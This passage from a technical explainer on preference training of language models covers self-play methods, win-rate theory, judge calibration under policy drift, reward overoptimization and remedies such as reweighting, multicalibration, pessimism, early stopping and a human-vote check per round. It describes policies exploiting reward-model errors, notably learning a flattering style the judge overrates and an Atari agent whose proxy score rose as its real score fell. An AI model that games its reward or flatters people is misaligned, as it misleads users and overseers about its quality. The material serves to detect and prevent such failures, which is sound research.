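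| Opponent during training | Preferred to the starting model | Preferred to the reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model only | 94% | 15% |
| Current policy (self-play) | 98% | 49% |
| Blend, one eighth starting model | 98% | 60% |

Training against the starting model alone did worst by far, plausibly because win rates have a ceiling. Once a policy beats its opponent 94% of the time, it can gain at most six more points, and the differences between good and excellent responses become too small to learn from. A judge that exaggerates its probabilities would bring the policy to that ceiling sooner. An opponent that improves along with the policy keeps most win probabilities near 0.5, where they can still rise or fall substantially.

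The comparison with reward maximisation is less informative. The two approaches used different preference models, and Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method's settings, so they don't claim that either is better. The evaluation also measures another model's preferences rather than people's.

### Confident verdicts on near-identical responses

Self-play repeatedly compares responses from the same policy, and many of them say nearly the same thing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, examined how PairRM handles such pairs. They used a small text encoder to turn each response into a vector, and measured the similarity $S$ of two responses as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. PairRM often gave large margins to pairs with a similarity above 0.9. The pattern was the same with two other encoders.

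Their main correction shrinks each win rate towards one half in proportion to the similarity of the pair:

$$w_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\big(w - \tfrac12\big).$$

At a similarity of 0.9, the win rate of 0.876 from the earlier example becomes 0.538, and the target falls from 376 nats to 38. A second change penalizes the policy when its internal representations of the winner and loser are too alike, which is meant to keep it able to tell responses apart when their targets are nearly equal.

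They trained Llama-3-8B with each change separately and with both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.7% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Targets shrunk by similarity | 38.4% | 43.9% | 46.2% |
| Representation penalty only | 37.0% | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| Both changes (S-SPPO) | 38.2% | 44.8% | 47.5% |

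On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, SPPO's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over the three rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. A score near 30% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so SPPO's decline could be chance, though Chen and colleagues describe it as a collapse caused by overconfident labels. When SPPO started from Mistral 7B, its score on the same benchmark improved steadily from 18.7 to 23.3, slightly below S-SPPO's 23.9.

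The gains on AlpacaEval are more consistent, since every modified version beat SPPO in every round. But the comparison isn't quite like for like, because Chen and colleagues evaluated the SPPO models that Wu and colleagues released rather than training their own, and the two groups selected the checkpoint for the next round differently.

It is also unclear whether similarity was the useful part of the correction. Responses from one policy to one prompt tend to be similar, so the formula shrinks nearly all targets, though some more than others. Shrinking them all by the same factor is equivalent to lowering $\eta$, which Chen and colleagues kept at 1,000. Running SPPO with all targets shrunk equally to the same average size as the corrected ones would show how much of the gain came from weaker training.

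More fundamentally, two answers can be very similar even when people strongly prefer one of them. Two copies of the loan answer could differ only in the monthly payment, which is right in one copy and wrong in the other. If 95% of people prefer the correct copy and the similarity is 0.98, the formula turns an accurate 0.95 into 0.51. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem for mathematics and code, where a single minus sign can make an answer wrong, and limit their main claims to ordinary conversation. They argue that the correction can weaken a preference but never reverse it. As evidence, they report that Llama-3-8B solved 78.9% of a set of school maths problems after S-SPPO and 78.2% after SPPO, which at least rules out serious damage.

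The reply holds for one pair but not for the game as a whole. In the circular example, suppose A and B are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.9, and 90% of people really do prefer A because B contains a mistake. If C is unlike both, the correction shrinks only the margin between A and B, from 0.4 to 0.04. The equilibrium shares of A, B and C move from 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. C goes from the most common response to the least common, and B becomes much more frequent despite its mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that the corrected game still has an equilibrium that self-play can approach, but it is an equilibrium of the corrected preferences. Only human votes on similar pairs could show whether those are closer to people's preferences than PairRM's originals. The experiments collected none, and they used language models to judge the final responses too.

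### Is win rate the right target?

Zhang and Ranganath argue that everything in preference learning should be understood through win rate. They prove that any evaluation of a policy that meets two conditions is a win rate. First, for a single prompt, response and opposing response, a higher preference probability must give a higher evaluation. Second, if the policy, the prompts or the opponent is a mixture, the evaluation must be the average of the evaluations of its parts, weighted by how common they are. The second condition allows any policy to be broken down into individual responses, and the first then determines how to score each comparison.

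The conditions rule out some popular measures, such as the share of a fixed set of pairs that a policy ranks correctly. This measure gives full weight to responses that the policy would almost never write.

The proof holds whether log-odds or plain probabilities are averaged, but the two averages can lead to different policies even when every probability is correct. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose Bradley-Terry rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. Suppose the policy must write the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two then gives the highest average reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always writing the third. But people prefer the third response to that mixture 50.5% of the time. A KL penalty can create this sort of constraint when the reference policy gives one response a much higher probability than another.

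Single votes can give an unbiased estimate of a plain win rate but not of average log-odds, a practical advantage of plain probability that the theorem doesn't cover. A vote is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so a score $f$ that depends on one vote has an average of $p\,f(1) + (1-p)\,f(0)$, which is a straight line in $p$, unlike log-odds. A developer with one random person's vote on each comparison can therefore train on a win rate without a calibrated model. Calibration becomes necessary when a judge or ranker replaces the voters.

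The second condition also excludes any evaluation that gives credit for variety, because variety is a property of the mixture and not of any one response. If 60% of people prefer the friendly loan answer, a policy that always writes it has a higher win rate against the other answer than a policy that writes each answer in proportion to its support. Someone who wants the policy to reflect the whole population, as Halpern and colleagues do, would therefore reject the condition, though not the proof.

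Zhang and Ranganath classify reward maximisation and Nash learning as optimising a win rate, but not DPO or IPO. IPO's best policy does maximise a win rate with a KL penalty, but a lower IPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. If the gap between two responses has grown beyond its target, reducing the loss makes the better response less likely relative to the worse one.

In their experiments, the methods that optimise a win rate directly did worse than the theory suggests, because they were hard to train. Optimisation success predicted the final result better than choices that change which policy is theoretically best. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend running win-rate methods with several random seeds, and using measured win rates to choose among checkpoints when training with DPO and similar methods. Correcting a judge's probabilities also changes which policy is theoretically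 best, so testing calibration would require several runs per version to separate its effect from random variation between runs.

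## What happens when the policy moves away from the tested data

A calibration test measures a model on a particular set of pairs. Errors on those pairs can cancel out, as they did for the judge that gave 0.7 to both coding and advice pairs, but they may not cancel on a different mix. A model can therefore be calibrated on one distribution of pairs and not on another. Preference training changes the distribution because it changes the policy that writes the responses the model scores.

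### Picking the best of n samples

Suppose a judge estimates each response's chance of beating a fixed comparison answer. It gives 0.80 to 20% of the policy's responses and 0.40 to the rest, and people's votes match both numbers on average. A developer samples four responses per prompt and keeps the one with the highest probability. At least one of the four gets 0.80 on 59% of prompts, so the judge predicts an average win rate of 0.64 for the selected responses. If the four are independent samples of the kind tested, the true win rate is also 0.64. Selection raises the share of responses rated 0.80, but it can't favour the overrated ones in that group because it uses only the judge's probability.

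This argument needs the judge to be calibrated on each prompt, not just across prompts. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of prompt:

| | Responses rated 0.80 | Their true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of prompt | 38% | 82% |
| Second kind of prompt | 2% | 42% |
| Both together | 20% | 80% |

The judge passes a calibration test that pools the prompts. But best-of-n selects one response per prompt, and as n grows, it more often selects one of the rare overrated responses to the second kind of prompt. Among selected responses rated 0.80, the true win rate falls to 73% when n is 16 and 63% when n is 100.

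*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a stronger condition under which any amount of optimization is safe. If each response's score equals its expected true reward given the preference data, a policy's average score equals its expected true reward, however the policy uses the data to choose responses. A calibration test can't establish that this condition holds for each response, because it checks only averages over many responses.

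### Why training gives no such assurance

Suppose that one in twenty of the responses rated 0.80 has a flattering style. People prefer the flattering responses to the comparison answer only 42% of the time, and the rest 82% of the time. The average is still 80%, so the judge is perfectly calibrated even though it overrates flattery by 38 points. Flattering responses make up 1% of everything the policy writes.

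Training then raises their share to 60%. Good responses make up another 20%, and the remaining 20% are still rated 0.40. The responses rated 0.80 now win only 52% of the time, and the judge's expected calibration error has risen from zero to 0.22. The judge's estimate of the policy's win rate has risen from 0.48 to 0.72, but the true win rate has risen only to 0.50.

This couldn't happen in the exact solution for reward maximisation, where two equally rewarded responses to a prompt become more likely by the same factor. Flattering responses would stay at one in twenty of those rated 0.80. But a language model's parameters affect all responses at once, and a style that works on every prompt is probably easier to learn than the many different ways of answering well.

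Even the exact solution can favour responses that the test never included. Suppose one response in 10,000 has an unusual style, and the reward model scores these responses 1 point higher than the rest. A test on 500 pairs would almost certainly include none of them. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies their odds by about 22,000, so they end up as 69% of responses.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model with low average error can still be badly wrong about the option it rates highest. Its examples come from statistics rather than language models. In one, the outcome of a treatment improves steadily with the dose and then collapses just before the maximum. If the collapse begins at 99% of the maximum dose, a straight line fitted to evenly spread data has a typical error of 0.06, on a scale where the best outcome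 is 1. But someone using the line to choose a dose would pick the maximum, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. Standard methods still estimated employment gains of about 60%. Training a second model on separate data to evaluate the assignments doesn't solve the problem, because both models can have the same bias. This also limits Bai and colleagues' test, which trained reward models on two halves of their data. A widening gap between the two models' scores is a useful warning, but if both halves lead the models to overrate flattery, the scores will rise together.

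### Reward models that overvalue particular language models

*CHARM* used existing reward models to score many language models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, then compared each language model's average score with its Chatbot Arena rating. Higher-rated models generally got higher scores, but some models scored far higher than their ratings justified. These overvalued models had all gone through preference optimization.

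The clearest case was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its Arena rating was 56 points below GPT-4o-mini's, which implies a 42% chance of winning a comparison. To measure the discrepancy, *CHARM* defines a mismatch degree,

$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat P - P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)},$$

where $P$ is the win rate implied by the ratings and $\hat P$ is the average probability from the reward model. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, the mismatch was 0.639, so it gave Gemma a win rate of about 79%. Three of the other four reward models had mismatches above 0.5, and the last had 0.162.

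The AlpacaEval judge also overvalued this Gemma model, giving it a length-controlled win rate of 72%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, which had a much higher Arena rating. This weakens the evidence for SPPO, since its gains were largely measured on the same benchmark.

*CHARM*'s correction adds a constant $\Delta$ to every Gemma score, chosen so that the average of $\sigma(s_{\text{Gemma}}+\Delta-s_{\text{GPT}})$ equals 42%. The shifted scores determine which response is labeled the winner in each of 20,000 pairs, and the reward model trains on those labels. This training reduced Skywork's mismatch from 0.639 to 0.03. Skywork's accuracy on the chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark whose responses differ subtly, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. With labels from the unshifted scores, its accuracy was 68.9%.

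Training on about 55,000 real Arena votes worked much worse. The mismatch fell only to 0.459, and average accuracy on RM-Bench dropped from 69.9% to 60.4%. *CHARM* attributes the remaining mismatch to a shortage of votes on the overvalued models. More human data may therefore help little if it doesn't cover the responses the reward model gets wrong.

The correction also slightly improved a policy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed 74.5% of the instructions in a standard test after DPO on the corrected labels, compared with 72.3% after DPO on the original labels. No human raters compared the two policies' responses.

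One constant is a crude correction, because the mismatch varied from 0.32 on mathematics to 0.89 on factual questions. Using a separate constant for each category raised average accuracy on RM-Bench from 71.4% to 72.3%. The constant can also penalise harmless features that the overvalued model has. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones, and afterwards 0.6 times as often. Arena ratings can't show whether people disliked the emojis.

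### Reward overoptimization

Researchers knew about this problem before it became prominent in language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) shows an agent trained to play an Atari game against a frozen reward model. The score the reward model gave the agent kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human votes would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model played the part of the humans. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models trained on the labels, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. As a policy drifted from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely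 followed

$$d(a - b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d(a' - b'\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

The constants depend on the reward model. Larger ones, and ones with more training data, allowed more improvement before the decline.

Rescaling the scores can't prevent the decline. Gao and colleagues recalibrated the smaller models this way only after the experiments, and best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which rescaling doesn't change.

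Gao and colleagues separate two errors. In the first, the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, so selecting high scores also favors responses whose noise happens to be high. When half the score's variance is noise, the true reward rises half as fast as the score, and halving every score would make it accurate again. Calibration can correct this error, which by itself would never make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the second error, which occurs on responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

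DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's verdicts measure quality.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues studied how much drift a given amount of data can support. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By their theory, the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times more comparisons justify only about 4.6 extra nats. The theory doesn't give the starting value, which depends on how well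 comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

### New votes and reweighted old ones

The most direct remedy is to collect votes on the current policy's responses and update the reward model. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting models. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that if a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score is higher by $b'd\log k$ than with a single round. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the starting policy.

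Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to get some of this benefit without new votes. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. For a policy $\pi_t$ and a starting policy $\pi_1$, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(A)\,\pi_t(B)}{\pi_1(A)\,\pi_1(B)}.$$

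Like the sampling theorem of Munos and colleagues, this correction relies on an imperfect reward model's best fit depending on which responses it trains on. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after two corrections, as scored by the gold model that had supplied the labels.

The weighting may explain only part of the gain. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely then keeps about 90% of its weight. Their method also measures drift from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Weighting also can't give the reward model information about a style missing from the old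 comparisons.

Another option is to keep the reward model unchanged and fit a new correction map to votes on current responses. In the flattery example, this would lower 0.80 to 0.52 for both the good responses and the flattering ones. The average would be right again, but the reward would still not favor the good ones.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups of pairs, including overlapping ones. If flattering responses are one of the groups, the judge has to assign them a probability of 0.42 and the good responses 0.82, so the errors can no longer cancel.

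*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to a 30-billion-parameter judge that states its confidence as a number. A language model turns each response into a vector. An algorithm then uses the difference between the two vectors in each pair to find groups of pairs, not defined in advance, where the judge's confidence doesn't match human preferences. It corrects the confidence for those groups.

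On five preference datasets, multicalibration reduced the error in the worst group by a median of 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for whether a response came from the judge's own model family. Specifying these groups to the algorithm reduced the errors further. Unlike temperature scaling, multicalibration can also change verdicts, and accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. But the test pairs came from the same datasets as the pairs used to fit the correction, so these results don't show what happens after a policy changes.

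In theory, a model can stay calibrated when the policy changes. *HappyMap* (2023) describes when a multicalibrated model gives good estimates on new data. The function that reweights the old data to match the new must be among those the model was calibrated against. If flattering responses go from 1% to 60% of the data, this function multiplies their weight by 60 and the weight of all other responses by about 0.4. A model calibrated on both groups would therefore stay calibrated, provided the mix within each group didn't change. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a more general version of the *HappyMap* result.

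The guarantee is weakest for rare groups. A thousand votes on the original policy would include only about ten on flattering responses, so the estimate of their win rate would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that people's preferences between any two responses don't change. This assumption could fail if people enjoy flattery at first but tire of it once most answers contain it. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to such changes, but the groups then have to depend on the votes as well as the responses.

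### Caution and early stopping

A developer can also give less weight to uncertain reward scores. Suppose five reward models give a flattering response an average score of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a good response 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves 0.6 and 1.2, so the good response ranks higher. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses this kind of pessimistic selection for best-of-n and proves bounds that favour it in a simplified model with linear rewards. The method fails if all five models overrate flattery by the same amount. It also needs a measure of uncertainty about the preference probability itself. A probability near 0.5 doesn't provide that, since a well-measured 60/40 split is a reliable label.

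Early stopping limits the damage from every kind of error, including ones nobody has identified. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It changed how far the policy drifted, but not the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward model's score keeps rising after quality has started to fall.

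### A check for one training round

About 600 human votes are enough for a useful check. For each of 400 prompts that training hasn't used, the developer pairs a response from the current policy with one from the policy at the start of the round. Another 200 pairs contain two responses from the current policy, because many training methods compare those. Both sets should be random samples, with the order of the responses shuffled. Comparing only current responses would miss any bias they all share, because it would cancel out of every score difference.

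One vote per pair is enough to test calibration, ideally from a different person in the target population each time. To test whether the model's probabilities separate close pairs from lopsided ones, the developer needs about five votes each on perhaps a hundred of the pairs.

Three plots cover the main risks. The first is a reliability diagram with about five bins, drawn separately for the two sets of pairs and compared with the diagram from before training. The second shows the current policy's predicted and actual win rates against the starting policy at each checkpoint. The third shows the average gap between predicted and actual win rates by topic, length and style, along with how common each has become. The styles whose share has grown most are the most important to check.

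The third plot can catch a problem well before the second. The table applies the check to the flattery example, with the starting policy supplying the comparison answers and 400 votes in total:

| Flattering share of responses | Overall gap, in points | Overall gap, in standard errors | Flattering pairs in the sample | Gap among them, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
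| 10% | 3.4 | 1.4 | 40 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 2.9 | 80 | 6.9 |
| 60% | 22.4 | 9.0 | 240 | 11.9 |

A reasonable rule is to stop training if the overall prediction is more than five points too high, which is two standard errors with 400 votes, or if the gap in any group exceeds three standard errors. The limit for groups is higher because, with twenty groups, a limit of two standard errors would raise about one false alarm per check. If fewer than half the votes go to the current policy, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint even if the probabilities are calibrated.

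After stopping, the developer can collect more votes on the group that failed, update the reward model and resume from the last checkpoint that passed. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate introduces a bias, because that win rate tends to overstate the checkpoint's true quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the overstatement. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each has 400 separate votes, the one with the highest win rate will look almost four points better than average by luck alone, so the developer needs to measure its win rate again on new votes.
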